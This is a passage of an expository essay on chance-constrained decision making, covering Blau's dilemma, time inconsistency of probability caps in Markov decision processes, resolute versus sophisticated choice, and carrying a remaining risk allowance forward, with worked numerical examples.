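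The two developers disagree only about whether to run the test. At a starting risk of 5%, releasing without a test is worth 0 to the developer who counts harm, and a perfect test raises the expected score to 95. The same test is worth −5 to the capped developer. LaValle's conclusion is correct because Blau's dilemma concerns whether to test, and a utility function can match every release decision without resolving that dilemma.

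The penalty of 2,000 and the 5% cap lead to the same release decisions only while the benefit of a release stays the same. If a release were worth 200, the developer with the penalty would accept risks up to 10%, but the cap would still be 5%. Bordley and Pollock (2008), in *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization*, raise a similar problem in engineering. When a designer maximises profit under a cap, multiplying all profits by a constant leaves the chosen design unchanged. The designer therefore omits the same safety measure whether it would cost a few dollars or a hundred billion.

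### Whether the utility must be linear

Jagannathan and LaValle also disagreed about the form of the utility function. Jagannathan had written it as U(z, F1, …, Fn), and by his account LaValle claimed that it must be linear in F1, which would make his results on chance constraints invalid. In *Response*, Jagannathan gave a counterexample and said that the claim rested on a misstated result.

If the F terms are probabilities, as the notation of the 1985 paper suggests, linearity would matter because expected utility is an average, in which the chance of harm counts in proportion to its size. Suppose a developer instead deducts 20,000p² from a release's benefit of 100, where p is the risk of harm. At a risk of 5%, the deduction is 50, so releasing is worth 50. A free test then moves the risk to either 4% or 6%, with equal probability. The deduction becomes 32 or 72, so releasing is worth 68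 or 28. Both are better than withholding, so the developer releases either way. But they average 48, so the test has an EVSI of −2 even though it changes no decision. With a proportional deduction of 1,000p, releasing would be worth 60 or 40, and the EVSI would be zero.

The deduction need not be linear in risk to prevent information from having negative value. If the deduction rises less than proportionally with risk, the score is convex in risk, and free information still can't lower it on average. Jagannathan could therefore be right that a non-linear function is acceptable without having answered LaValle's main objection. A function under which information never has negative value cannot be equivalent to a capped problem in which it sometimes does.

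In the last contribution to the exchange, a note titled *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, the decision theorist Robert Nau re-examined both the equivalence and the strange values that caps give to information. He used a numerical example of Jagannathan's to illustrate the difficulties of "explaining" the value of information within chance-constrained programming. The table above shows one such difficulty. The capped developer's gain of 45 is the difference between two scores obtained at different rates of exchange between risk and benefit. No single utility function underlies both scores, so although the 45 looks like an ordinary value of information, it is unclear what it measures beyond the change in the objective.

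### What the exchange settled

Blau's ordering held, but only when the cap is re-applied. Charnes and colleagues had left the choice of cap to the modeller in 1972, so a defender of chance constraints could fairly say that the negative values come from one version of the method. Explaining those values away with a utility function fails under either version, because the equivalence holds only while the information stays the same.

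Planners kept using chance constraints, though whether they should remained an open question. Bordley and Pollock list applications in energy, water resources, telecommunications, insurance and several other fields, but count "Blau's Dilemma" among the method's unattractive properties. They also compare two designs, one that meets its safety constraints with exactly the required probability and another that always meets them but costs a penny more. A probability cap selects the cheaper design, and they warn that a court might hold the company liable if someone is hurt.

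Bordley and Pollock accept that many engineers find utility functions hard to specify, and they propose a method that does not require engineers to state one directly. The engineer describes an uncertain target, such as the performance that customers will require, and maximises the probability of both meeting the target and satisfying every constraint. This is equivalent to maximising expected utility, where the utility of a result is the probability that it meets the target.

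Suppose the developer in the release example needs to reach a funding target. A harmless release always reaches it, withholding reaches it half the time, and a harmful release counts as a failure. At a 5% risk, releasing untested succeeds with probability 95%. With a perfect test, the developer releases harmless systems and withholds harmful ones, which raises the probability of success to 95% plus half of 5%, or 97.5%. The test now has positive value, and Bordley and Pollock state that their method never produces Blau's dilemma. But the developer has given up the cap to get this result, and without a test would release at any risk up to 50%.

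A 5% cap is hard to defend on the ground that safety should never be traded against benefit. Someone who thinks harm is infinitely worse than a lost benefit has no reason to accept a 5% chance of it. That preference violates the Archimedean axiom, which rules out treating one outcome as infinitely worse than another. Bordley and Pollock cite a 1998 review by Fishburn and LaValle, which concluded that this is the only von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom that can defensibly be violated. Bordley and Pollock advise people with this preference to choose only among options that carry no risk of violating the constraints, but they add that in most engineering problems no such option exists or none is affordable.

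## How a cap overturns an earlier plan

Most methods for planning in stages rely on the principle of optimality, which the mathematician Richard Bellman formulated in the 1950s. Under this principle, whatever the first state and the first decision may be, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy are themselves optimal for the state that the first decision leads to. Let V(x) be the highest expected total reward obtainable from state x, and r(x, a) the immediate reward of action a. Then

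V(x) = max over a of { r(x, a) + E( V(next state) | x, a ) }.

A planner can therefore start from the last decision and work backwards, without needing to know how the process reached each state.

The proof works by swapping one continuation for another. Suppose an optimal policy reaches state y with probability 0.5, and another continuation from y has an expected reward higher by 10. Switching to it would raise the policy's overall expected reward by 5, so the policy could not have been optimal. A cap can rule out this swap because the better continuation may carry more risk, which may put the whole policy over the cap even though the continuation would stay within it on its own.

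### Haviv's example

Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that a constrained Markov decision process can have a unique optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reproduce his example. A process starts in state x. With probability 0.5 it enters chain 1, a group of states that it never leaves and that pays nothing. Otherwise it moves to state y, where the decision-maker makes the only choice in the problem. Action a leads to chain 2, which pays $10 per period, and action b leads to chain 3, which pays $20.

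The process spends 20% of its time in bad states in chain 1, 5% in chain 2 and 10% in chain 3. The constraint is that the expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

| Action at y | Expected reward per period, from x | Share of time in bad states, from x | Share of time in bad states, from y |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $5 | 0.5(0.2 + 0.05) = 0.125 | 0.05 |
| b | $10 | 0.5(0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15 | 0.10 |

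Evaluated at x, only a meets the constraint, so the optimal policy is to choose a on reaching y. Evaluated at y, both actions meet it, and b yields twice the reward. A decision-maker who solves the problem again at y with the same limit therefore switches from a to b, even though the original policy already specified what to do at y.

Here the later check allows an action that the plan had ruled out, whereas in the release example it stopped a release that the plan had called for. Switching to b doubles the expected reward but breaks the cap as applied at the start, because the share from x is then 0.15. This is consistent with the earlier proof that the re-applied cap is stricter, because that proof requires the re-applied cap to hold on every branch. In chain 1 the share is 0.2 whatever anyone does, so the cap is breached there, but a decision-maker who re-applies it only where there is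 a choice never counts that breach.

Haviv's limit applies to a share of time, but the arithmetic is the same for a probability. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe, 2023) restates the example with the three percentages as probabilities of reaching an unsafe set of states, and the reversal still occurs.

Haviv's version depends on the process being unable to move between the chains. If it could always get from any state to any other, the long-run share of time in bad states under a given policy would be the same from every starting point, and the limit would mean the same thing at y as at x. Misra and colleagues note that much work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, assumes this kind of structure and so avoids the counterexample. The assumption fails when the process must reach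 a target while avoiding an unsafe region and stops on reaching either one. It also fails when harm is irreversible, so the reversal matters for probability caps in particular.

### A journey with a limit on risk

In Haviv's example, solving the problem again increases the reward but breaks the original limit. Solving again can also leave the decision-maker worse off in every possible case, as Osogami and Morimura (2012) show with the example of a road trip in *Time-Consistency of Optimization Problems*.

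A traveller wants to get from A to C as quickly as possible without risking a huge delay. There are two intermediate points, B and B′. Traffic is normal with probability 80% and busy with probability 20%, and the traveller learns which only on arriving at B or B′. The journey times, in minutes, are as follows.

| Road | Normal traffic | Busy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 10 | 10 |
| A to B′ | 10 | 10 |
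| B′ to B | 5 | 5 |
| B to C | 50 | 110 |
| B′ to C | 60 | 70 (probability 80%) or 150 (probability 20%) |

The road from B′ to C is slightly slower than the road from B in normal traffic. In busy traffic it is usually much faster, but it has a one-in-five chance of a very long delay. A traveller at B′ can go straight to C or detour through B.

Osogami and Morimura limit the risk with the entropic risk measure, defined for a travel time X as

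(1/γ) ln E( exp(γX) ).

If a journey is certain to take c minutes, the measure equals c. For an uncertain journey, it is higher than the mean because the exponential gives long delays extra weight, which increases with γ. The traveller minimises expected time while keeping this measure, with γ = 0.1, at or below 130 minutes.

There are five strategies. The first two columns of figures below come from Osogami and Morimura, and the last follows from the journey times.

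| Strategy | Expected time | Entropic risk measure | Chance of more than 150 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Via B | 72.0 | 104.0 | 0% |
| Via B′, then straight to C | 75.2 | 127.8 | 4% |
| Via B′, then detour through B | 77.0 | 109.0 | 0% |
| Via B′, detour if normal, straight to C if busy | 71.2 | 127.8 | 4% |
| Via B′, straight to C if normal, detour if busy | 81.0 | 109.1 | 0% |

All five meet the limit, and the fourth has the lowest expected time, so the traveller sets out for B′. If traffic is normal, the total time is 65 minutes by the detour and 70 by the straight road, so a new calculation confirms the plan.

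If traffic is busy, the plan is to go straight to C. That route has an expected total of 96 minutes, but its entropic risk measure has risen to 143.9, which is over the limit. The detour always takes 125 minutes, so its risk measure is 125 and it is the only permitted route. A traveller who solves the problem again at B′ therefore takes the detour in busy traffic as well.

This traveller always follows the route A–B′–B–C, which takes 65 minutes in normal traffic and 125 in busy traffic. The route A–B–C was available from the start and takes 60 and 120. The traveller solves the problem correctly at each stage but still takes a route that is five minutes longer, whatever the traffic. Osogami and Morimura conclude that decisions are irrational if they come from a problem whose optimal solution depends on when one solves it.

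The plan reverses because the limit stays at 130 minutes while the traveller's information changes. The entropic risk measure does not cause the reversal. Osogami and Morimura point out that this measure, like the expected value, is time-consistent in the sense usually applied to risk measures.

### The same reversal under a probability cap

A plain probability cap gives the same result. The following version is derived from the journey times above and does not appear in Osogami and Morimura's paper.

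Suppose a cap replaces the entropic limit, so that the probability of a journey longer than 150 minutes must not exceed 5%. The only such journey takes 160 minutes. It occurs if traffic is busy, the traveller goes straight from B′ to C, and the long delay happens. The fourth strategy therefore has a risk of 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which the cap allows. Its expected time of 71.2 minutes is still the lowest, so the traveller again sets out for B′.

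If the traveller finds busy traffic there, the chance of a 160-minute journey by the straight road is 20%, four times the cap. Re-applying the cap forces the detour, so the journey again takes 65 or 125 minutes. The expected time rises from the planned 71.2 minutes to 77.

Any cap of at least 4% but below 20% allows the plan at A and forbids it at B′ in busy traffic. A cap below 4% forbids the plan from the start, so the traveller goes via B. A cap of 20% or more permits the plan throughout.

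The same journey also shows that free information can have negative value. Suppose the traveller has reached B′ but cannot find out about the traffic before choosing a road. Going straight to C has a 4% risk, which the cap allows, and an expected total of 75.2 minutes, which is less than the detour's 77. Now suppose the traveller gets a free traffic report. Under the re-applied cap, the traveller takes the detour in normal traffic because it is faster, and in busy traffic because the cap requires it. The expected time is then 77 minutes, so the report adds 1.8 minutes on average. If the traveller checks the cap only at the start, the report reduces the expected time by 4 minutes, to 71.2.

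The reversal and the loss both happen because re-applying the cap rules out the straight road in busy traffic, just as it ruled out release after a flag in the release example.

### Three kinds of agent

Economists studied people who overturn their own plans well before anyone found the problem in constrained decision processes. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who divides a fixed stock of consumption over time and gives less weight to later consumption. In 1956, this person plans how much to consume in 1957 and in 1958. When 1957 becomes the present, the person may give it more weight relative to 1958 than they did a year earlier, and so consume more than planned. Strotz showed that the person will keep to the original plan only if they discount all future dates at a constant rate.

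Strotz's model has no uncertainty. His consumer's preferences change as time passes, while the capped traveller applies an unchanged rule to new probabilities. But both make a plan they will later reject, and both can deal with this in the same ways.

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* traces how later writers developed Strotz's analysis. In 1976, the economist Peter Hammond illustrated it with a person deciding whether to try an addictive drug. The person's first choice is to take the drug for a while and stop before it does harm, their second is never to start, and their last is to become an addict. But once they have started, they will prefer to continue.

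A myopic person starts, planning to stop, but becomes an addict. A sophisticated person foresees that they would not stop, so they never start. In 1990, the philosopher Edward McClennen gave a full account of another type, the resolute person, who starts and then stops as planned, despite wanting by then to continue.

Each of these people would take a different journey under the 5% cap.

| Traveller | Route | Expected time | Chance of more than 150 minutes |
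|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic: solves the problem again at B′ without having foreseen the result | A–B′–B–C | 77.0 | 0% |
| Sophisticated: foresees the reversal | A–B–C | 72.0 | 0% |
| Resolute: keeps to the plan | A–B′, then detour if normal and straight to C if busy | 71.2 | 4% |

The sophisticated traveller works backwards. At B′ they would take the detour whatever the traffic, because the re-applied cap requires it in busy traffic and it is faster in normal traffic. Going to B′ therefore means a journey of 65 or 125 minutes, so it is better to go via B, which takes 60 or 120.

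The myopic traveller has clearly made a mistake, because the sophisticated traveller is five minutes faster in every case with the same rule and the same roads. The choice between sophisticated and resolute travel is closer. Keeping to the plan saves 0.8 minutes on average but brings back a 4% chance of a 160-minute journey. The objective ranks the resolute traveller first because reducing risk below the cap doesn't improve the ranking. Anyone whose dislike of very long delays goes beyond the cap could reasonably choose the 72-minute route.

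Strotz also described how a person can get the benefits of resolve without relying on willpower, by precommitting. This means removing later options or arranging a penalty for using them. His article opens with Odysseus asking his crew to tie him to the mast. In the journey, the traveller would have to block the detour at B′, but only in busy traffic. If the detour were closed in all conditions, the expected time via B′ would be 75.2 minutes, and the traveller would do better to go via B. Strotz thought uncertainty was the main reason people do not precommit more often, because it makes them value keeping their options open.

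In the release example, a myopic developer plans to run the perfect test and release whatever it shows, but then withholds the faulty systems and gets 95. A sophisticated developer foresees this reversal and refuses the test, while a resolute one runs it and releases in every case. Both get 100, so the EVPI of −5 is the loss caused by the reversal.

In Haviv's example, a sophisticated decision-maker at x can predict the switch to b but cannot prevent it, because the first decision comes at y. Only a decision-maker who is resolute or can precommit keeps the share of bad time within 0.125.

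### Machina's defence of risks already borne

A resolute traveller who finds busy traffic at B′ takes a road with a 20% chance of a delay, even though the cap is meant to limit that chance to 5%. Whether this can be rational is part of a wider dispute about preferences that violate expected utility. The dispute covers probability caps because they violate the independence condition, as the coin-toss example showed.

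Lotito presents Howard Raiffa's well-known 1968 argument against such preferences. An urn contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and someone draws a ball at random. If it is orange, they win a fixed prize. If it is white, they choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. Before the draw, they must announce what they would choose after a white ball.

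If the orange prize is also $1 million, many people say they would take the certain million, because they don't want to spoil a sure thing. If the orange prize is nothing, many say they would take the gamble. This pattern is known as the Allais paradox. But someone who has drawn a white ball can no longer win the orange prize, so they face the same choice in both cases. If they now consider only what lies ahead, they will choose the same way in both cases and go against what they said in one of them.

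In 1989, the economist Mark Machina replied that this argument assumes consequentialism, which in this debate means treating the rest of a decision tree as a new problem with no history. Expected utility maximisers can do this because they evaluate each branch separately. People with other preferences do not, so an argument that makes them start doing so halfway through the tree assumes its own conclusion. For these people, Machina wrote, a risk they faced that did not materialise is gone in the sense of having been "consumed (or 'borne')", but is still relevant to what they do next.

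To apply this idea, the decision-maker keeps in the calculation the branches that did not occur, with their original probabilities. At B′ in busy traffic, the traveller calculates the risk of going straight to C as 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, the same as at A. The cap still permits the straight road, so the plan stands. Lotito regards Machina's approach as substantially equivalent to McClennen's resolute choice, although the two differ in form.

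Machina's reply leaves open what a decision-maker loses by rejecting consequentialism. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, state a theorem they credit to Hammond. A consequentialist must maximise expected utility if they always carry out the plan that leads to the best available gamble, have preferences that change smoothly with the probabilities, and prefer gambles that are better in the obvious sense. Preferences under a cap jump at the level α, so the theorem does not cover them directly, but the journey shows the same conflict. The myopic traveller fails to carry out the plan, the sophisticated traveller gives up the best plan, and the resolute traveller gives up consequentialism.

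Gul and Lantto also limit Machina's defence. They accept that a risk already borne may matter when it has changed what the person can still get, for example by causing disappointment. But if the person's options are the same as before, they argue, there is nothing to be disappointed about, and whatever was the best choice at the start should still be acceptable. They call this requirement weak consequentialism.

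Caps can conflict even with this requirement. When the developer's system had a 10% chance of being faulty, the initial cap was 5% and no test was available, the best policy was to toss a coin and release on heads. If the coin lands heads, the developer still has the same system with the same 10% risk, and could toss again. On Machina's approach, the developer releases, because the chance that the coin could have landed tails still counts and brings the overall risk to 5%. A second toss would halve the overall chance of release, and with it the objective, so the developer no longer finds tossing acceptable. By Gul and Lantto's standard this is unreasonable, since the first toss has changed none of the options.

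A developer who looks only forward does no better. After heads, the risk of release is still 10%, so the re-applied cap forbids release but allows another toss. The same is true after each further heads, so the developer keeps tossing until the coin lands tails and never releases the system, even though the original policy gave a 50% chance of release.

Machina gave an example in which refusing a second toss seems right. A mother has one indivisible treat and tosses a coin to decide which of her two children will get it. When the loser asks for another toss, she can reply that both children have already had a fair chance. Gul and Lantto answer that examples like this depend on fairness between people and may matter less for decisions under risk in general. (Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, have since re-examined the argument about inconsistency for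 people who value fairness.) The developer cannot appeal to fairness between people, so its reason for releasing after heads has to be that the cap applies to the whole policy, including what it would have done after tails.

### Branches that can no longer happen

Haviv had objected to the same feature of the cap. According to Chong and colleagues, he thought it intuitively clear that the decision-maker should choose b at y. The only drawback of b is the time the process would have spent in bad states in chain 1, and a process that has reached y will never enter chain 1. He concluded that the problem was the form of the constraint, and preferred a constraint that must hold on every path the process can take.

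Shapiro (2008), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, turns this intuition into a general criterion. Planners already accept that a decision cannot depend on information that has yet to arrive. Shapiro adds that the best decision at any point should not depend on scenarios that the decision-maker already knows cannot happen, and calls a problem that meets this requirement time-consistent.

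A small change to the journey shows how the initial cap fails Shapiro's test. Suppose the chance of busy traffic had been 30% instead of 20%, with the same journey times. The fourth strategy's risk would have been 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, and the cap would have forbidden it. For a traveller at B′ in busy traffic, the roads to C and their chances of delay are the same in both versions. Yet the initial cap allows the straight road only in the original version, because normal traffic was more likely at the start of that journey.

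Shapiro's criterion is close to Bellman's principle, but a problem can be solvable by Bellman's method and still fail Shapiro's criterion. One of Shapiro's examples adds up the average cost in the worst cases at each of several stages. To calculate each average, the planner chooses a threshold that separates the worst cases from the rest. If the planner sets all the thresholds at the start and carries them forward, the problem can be solved backwards with equations like Bellman's. But the best thresholds depend on every scenario in the tree, including those that later become impossible. The later decisions therefore depend on those impossible scenarios too, which violates Shapiro's criterion.

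The same distinction applies to Haviv's example. Chong and colleagues show that action a becomes optimal at y again if the limit there is tightened to 0.05, which restores a form of Bellman's principle. They doubt that this would have satisfied Haviv, because the new limit still depends on what might have happened in chain 1. Misra and colleagues also reject the tightened limit, because they think safety guarantees should not change with past outcomes. Their method attaches a separate penalty to each state and selects b. But by their own figures, b has a risk of 0.15 from the start, so their method makes the plan consistent by exceeding the original limit of 0.125.

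Chong and colleagues strengthen Haviv's objection with an example in which a cap allows too much risk in one branch because that branch is unlikely. Someone wants to keep the chance of going broke before retirement to at most 30%, and has a tiny chance of winning a lottery. If they do not win, buying a yacht would bring the risk to 40%, so they go without one and have a risk of 20%. If they win, they can save the money or squander it. When the chance of winning is below one in eleven, the best policy is to squander it, however likely this is to ruin them. If the chance of winning is 1%, even certain ruin after a win leaves the overall risk at 0.99 × 20% + 1%, or 20.8%, which is still well below the cap.

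The same weakness lets a developer release a system after finding a fault in it. It is a serious argument against using an initial cap to guide behaviour after rare events. Shapiro draws a more modest conclusion, noting that a policy that fails the criterion can still be carried out. The criterion is a consideration for the planner when choosing what to optimise.

How much weight it deserves depends on whether the other branches are merely hypothetical. Suppose a coach company runs 1,000 journeys a year from A to C, and traffic varies independently between journeys. If its drivers follow the original plan, they will meet normal traffic on about 800 journeys and busy traffic on about 200, and about 40 journeys will take more than 150 minutes. For a driver in busy traffic, normal traffic is a branch that can no longer happen, but it did happen on most of the company's other journeys. If the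 limit is 5% late arrivals over the year, the company has a good reason to count those journeys and can defend the plan by its yearly total, which someone making the journey once cannot do. The passengers on a coach in busy traffic still face a 20% chance of a long delay, so if the limit is a promise to each of them about the rest of the journey, the plan breaks it.

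## Carrying the remaining risk allowance forward

A coach company limits late arrivals to 5% over the year. If it tells every driver to keep the chance of a late arrival below 5%, drivers in busy traffic can't take the straight road, which the company's plan depends on. But traffic is busy on only 20% of journeys, and the other 80% carry no risk under the plan, so the company can instead allow drivers in busy traffic a risk of up to 0.05/0.2 = 25% without breaking the yearly limit. They can then take the straight road, which carries a risk of 20%.

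This repair keeps the initial cap but lets the limit on later decisions change as evidence arrives. At each stage the decision-maker has a remaining risk allowance, which is the risk still permitted from that point on. Control engineers call it the risk-to-go. It can be larger than the initial cap, as the drivers' 25% is, because it applies only to the branch that has occurred. Someone who solves the problem again partway through uses the allowance in place of α, and so needs to know both the allowance and the current state of the process.

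### The limit at a later state

A theorem by Chong and colleagues gives the general form of the drivers' instruction. A policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal at any later state y that it can reach, if the limit at y takes account of the risk the policy runs elsewhere:

limit at y = (α − P(not at y) × average risk when not at y) / P(at y).

In Haviv's example, the process enters chain 1 with probability 0.5 and then spends 20% of its time in bad states. This contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 toward the overall limit of 0.125, leaving 0.025 for the case where the process reaches y. That case also has probability 0.5, so the limit at y is 0.025/0.5 = 0.05. Action a meets this limit exactly, but action b exceeds it at 0.10, so recalculating at y with this limit agrees with the original plan.

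This is because the tighter limit makes Bellman's swapping argument work again. Suppose some other continuation from y had a higher reward than a and kept its share of bad time within 0.05. Replacing a with it would raise the reward from x, and the overall share of bad time would still be at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, so the original policy would not have been optimal. The argument failed before because a better continuation might use too much risk, and the tighter limit excludes exactly those continuations.

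The theorem's formal conditions don't cover Haviv's example. They require a nonnegative penalty on bad time that makes every chain the policy might enter equally good after the penalty is subtracted from its reward. Chain 2 has a higher reward and less bad time than chain 1, so no such penalty can make them equal. The conclusion still holds because the swapping argument doesn't need a penalty.

### Two rules of accounting

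Chong and colleagues start from an optimal policy and work out the limits that go with it. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, find the policy and the limits together. In their version of Bellman's equation, a decision-maker in state x with allowance β chooses an action a and also an allowance β′(x′) for each state x′ that might come next. For rewards and probabilities of harm, the equation is

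V(x, β) = max over a and β′ of { reward(x, a) + Σ P(x′ | x, a) · V(x′, β′(x′)) }

subject to Σ P(x′ | x, a) · β′(x′) ≤ β.

The second line requires the allowances on the branches, each weighted by the probability of its branch, to add up to no more than the current allowance, which is α at the start. No branch can receive less than the lowest risk achievable on it, so in Haviv's example chain 1 must receive 0.2, which leaves only 0.05 for y.

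The second rule covers stages that can themselves cause harm. Suppose a stage causes harm with probability r. On the harmed branch the bad outcome has already happened, so its probability is 1 and the branch uses an allowance of 1. If β′ is the allowance after surviving the stage, the first rule gives r × 1 + (1 − r) × β′ ≤ α, and therefore

β′ = (α − r)/(1 − r).

If the cap is 5% and the first stage carries a 2% risk, the allowance after surviving that stage is 0.03/0.98, or about 3.06%. This is slightly more than the 3% that subtraction would give, because the decision-maker reaches the second stage in only 98% of cases. A decision-maker who wanted to spread the cap evenly over five stages could run a risk of about 1.02% at each. Applying the full 5% afresh at each stage would allow a total risk of about 22.6%.

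These rules also stop the endless coin-tossing of the developer whose system has a 10% chance of being faulty. Under a 5% cap, the developer planned to toss a coin and release on heads. The first rule lets the developer assign an allowance of 10% to heads and none to tails, which averages to 5%. After heads, releasing uses the whole 10% and earns 100, while tossing again would earn only 50, so the developer releases as planned.

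Carrying the remaining allowance forward requires a larger calculation. Because the allowance can take any value in a range, the planner has to find the best action in each state for every allowance that might remain when the process gets there. But the calculation can again run backwards from the last decision, and it produces a complete policy.

### Squander or save

Chow and Pavone test their method on the lottery example, with a 10% chance of winning and a cap of 0.3 on the probability of going broke. After a win, squandering brings 50 units of satisfaction and makes going broke certain, while saving brings 30 units with a 5% risk of going broke. After a loss, squandering brings 20 units with a 40% risk, and saving brings 10 with a 20% risk. There are four policies that don't use coin tosses to choose between squandering and saving.

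| After a win | After a loss | Value | Risk of going broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squander | Squander | 23 | 0.46 |
| Save | Squander | 21 | 0.365 |
| Squander | Save | 14 | 0.28 |
| Save | Save | 12 | 0.185 |

Only the last two meet the cap, and the better of them is to squander after a win and save after a loss. The person can assign an allowance of 1 to winning and 0.2 to losing, for a weighted average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The allowance for winning is more than three times the cap and permits certain ruin.

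Chow and Pavone give a different answer. They count satisfaction as a negative cost and report an optimum of −12, with saving in both cases. But their own figures give −14, and earlier in the same example they say that the best policy at the outset is to squander after a win. Someone who re-applied the cap of 0.3 after the lottery would save in both cases, because squandering would then break the cap whether they had won or lost. The slip doesn't affect Chow and Pavone's equation, but it makes the carried allowance look as strict as the re-applied cap, when the carried allowance permits much more risk after a win.

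The allowance is permissive because winning is unlikely. If the chance of winning is ε and the person saves after a loss, the allowance after a win can be as high as 0.2 + 0.1/ε. This is 0.4 when winning is as likely as losing, so a winner would have to save. At a 10% chance of winning it is 1.2, which is no limit. Certain ruin after a win fits within the cap for any chance of winning up to one in eight, so the threshold of one in eleven that Chong and colleagues give is stricter than necessary.

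### Mixing two policies by lot

The optimum of 14 has a risk of 0.28, below the cap of 0.3. The person can use the remaining 0.02 by drawing lots between policies. Suppose that at the outset they decide to save after a win and draw a lot to settle what they will do after a loss, with a probability of 0.64 that they squander and 0.36 that they save. The risk is then 0.3, and the value rises from 14 to about 17.75.

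A winner now saves. After a loss, squandering adds 10 in value for 0.2 more risk, a rate of 50 per unit of risk. After a win, it adds 20 for 0.95 more risk, a rate of about 21. Once drawing lots lets the person divide risk finely, they take risk where it adds the most value per unit, and the rarity of a win is no longer enough to make squandering attractive. Squandering would again be the best choice after a win if it brought 80 instead of 50, because the rate would then be about 53.

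Schmid and colleagues draw lots in this way to solve problems with a joint chance constraint. The system's current position doesn't show whether it has left its safe region before, so they add a binary state that starts at 1, changes to 0 the first time the system leaves the region, and stays there. The average final value of this state is the probability that the whole run was safe.

The method then replaces the constraint with a reward λ for finishing with the binary state still at 1. For any fixed λ, this is an ordinary problem without a cap, which Bellman's method solves. A higher λ gives a policy that is at least as safe and at least as expensive. The algorithm repeatedly halves the range containing the right λ until it has one policy that is slightly too risky and another that is safe enough. A random draw before the run starts chooses between them. If their probabilities of safety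 are 88% and 93% and the requirement is 90%, the draw picks the safer policy with probability (90 − 88)/(93 − 88), or 40%.

A lottery over at most two policies is always enough to achieve the lowest cost at a required level of safety. Each policy has a cost and a probability of safety, so it is a point on a plane, and a lottery between two policies can reach any point on the line between them. A lottery over three or more can also reach points inside the shape that these lines enclose, but the lowest cost is always on the edge, where every point lies between two policies.

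Schmid and colleagues compare their method with a 2015 method by Masahiro Ono and colleagues, which adds up the probabilities of being outside the safe region at each step. The sum therefore counts a run once for every step it spends outside. In a three-step example, one policy has a 10% chance of being unsafe from the first step on, and another has a 20% chance of becoming unsafe only at the last step. The sum is 0.3 for the first policy and 0.2 for the second, so the older method ranks the second as safer, although that policy is twice as likely to fail.

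The first comparison uses a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed through random disturbances, with a penalty that grows with its distance from a target. At 90% safety, the average penalty is 7,260 with the new method and 7,580 with the older one. The second uses a simulated fishery over 100 time steps, where the aim is to catch as much as possible with a 75% chance that the stock never falls below 13 units. The catch is 130.13 units with the new method and 121.69 with the older one. The older method's sum overstates the risk, which would have made the fishery problem appear impossible, so Schmid and colleagues kept that method's way of planning but measured its safety exactly. The gains are about 4% and 7%, on simplified models, but they come without any increase in the probability of a breach.

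### After a breach

Part of these gains comes from what the controller does after it has failed. Once the vehicle enters the forbidden area, the new method keeps it crossing if that is the best route under its objective, while the older method makes it leave as fast as it can. In the fishery, a stock that falls below 13 units almost never recovers, even if fishing stops, and the new method then fishes for whatever is left.

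This follows from the constraint, which limits the probability that a run contains any breach. After one breach, the run counts as a single failure whatever the controller does next. In the accounting above, the harmed branch has an allowance of 1, so no later action can exceed it. The controller therefore ignores safety for the rest of the run and only reduces cost.

The best policy may also deliberately choose an action that is likely to breach the limit, if the situation is rare enough and every safe action there scores poorly on the objective. It then keeps the other runs safe. Schmid and colleagues call such policies "controversial" for many applications. They say their formulation suits systems that return to the same starting state after each run, repeat indefinitely, and have constraints that no longer matter once broken.

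A fishery that has collapsed may come close to the last condition, but a vehicle in a forbidden area usually does not, because every further minute there may injure someone else. A planner for such a vehicle needs a constraint that measures how much harm occurs, such as the time spent outside the safe region. Haviv's limit and the older method's sum both do this. Such a constraint does not always make the controller cautious. In the fishery, the older method avoids a collapse until near the end and then deliberately causes one, because a late collapse adds few unsafe steps.

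### The whole distribution as the state

Carpentier and colleagues had already described a more general repair in their 2010 paper about the manager who controls a stock of goods. They show that when the probability of a bad final stock is capped, the manager's rule should depend on both the current stock and its whole probability distribution as seen from the start.

So on Tuesday the manager knows exactly how much is in the warehouse but still takes into account how likely every other amount was. The initial cap requires this because it limits the final distribution. Once the manager has fixed a rule for each day, each day's distribution determines the next day's. The distribution can therefore serve as the state of a deterministic problem, and Bellman's method works. At the last stage, the cost is infinite if the distribution breaks the cap.

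Carpentier and colleagues admit that nobody can solve this equation in practice. Even with ten possible stock levels, a distribution takes nine numbers to describe, and with a continuous stock it takes infinitely many. The remaining allowance can replace all of them with a single number because the branches affect one another only through the total risk they use. A decision-maker on one branch therefore doesn't need to know how the others used their share. In the same paper, Carpentier and colleagues noted that a binary state would handle joint chance constraints, well before Schmid and colleagues built an algorithm on it.

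### What one cap should cover

The accounting rules don't determine which acts share an allowance, so someone has to decide. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised this problem for moral theories that absolutely forbid some acts, such as killing an innocent person. One way to apply such a prohibition under uncertainty is to forbid an act only if its probability of breaking the prohibition is above some threshold.

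In their example, two skiers are heading down a mountain by different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless a marksman shoots the skier first. The marksman may kill someone who is deliberately attacking others but not someone who is unaware of the danger, and doesn't know which description fits either skier. Suppose each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent, and the threshold is 5%. Each shot is permissible by itself, but the probability that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so shooting both is forbidden. It is hard to see why it should matter whether the marksman hits both with one bullet or uses two.

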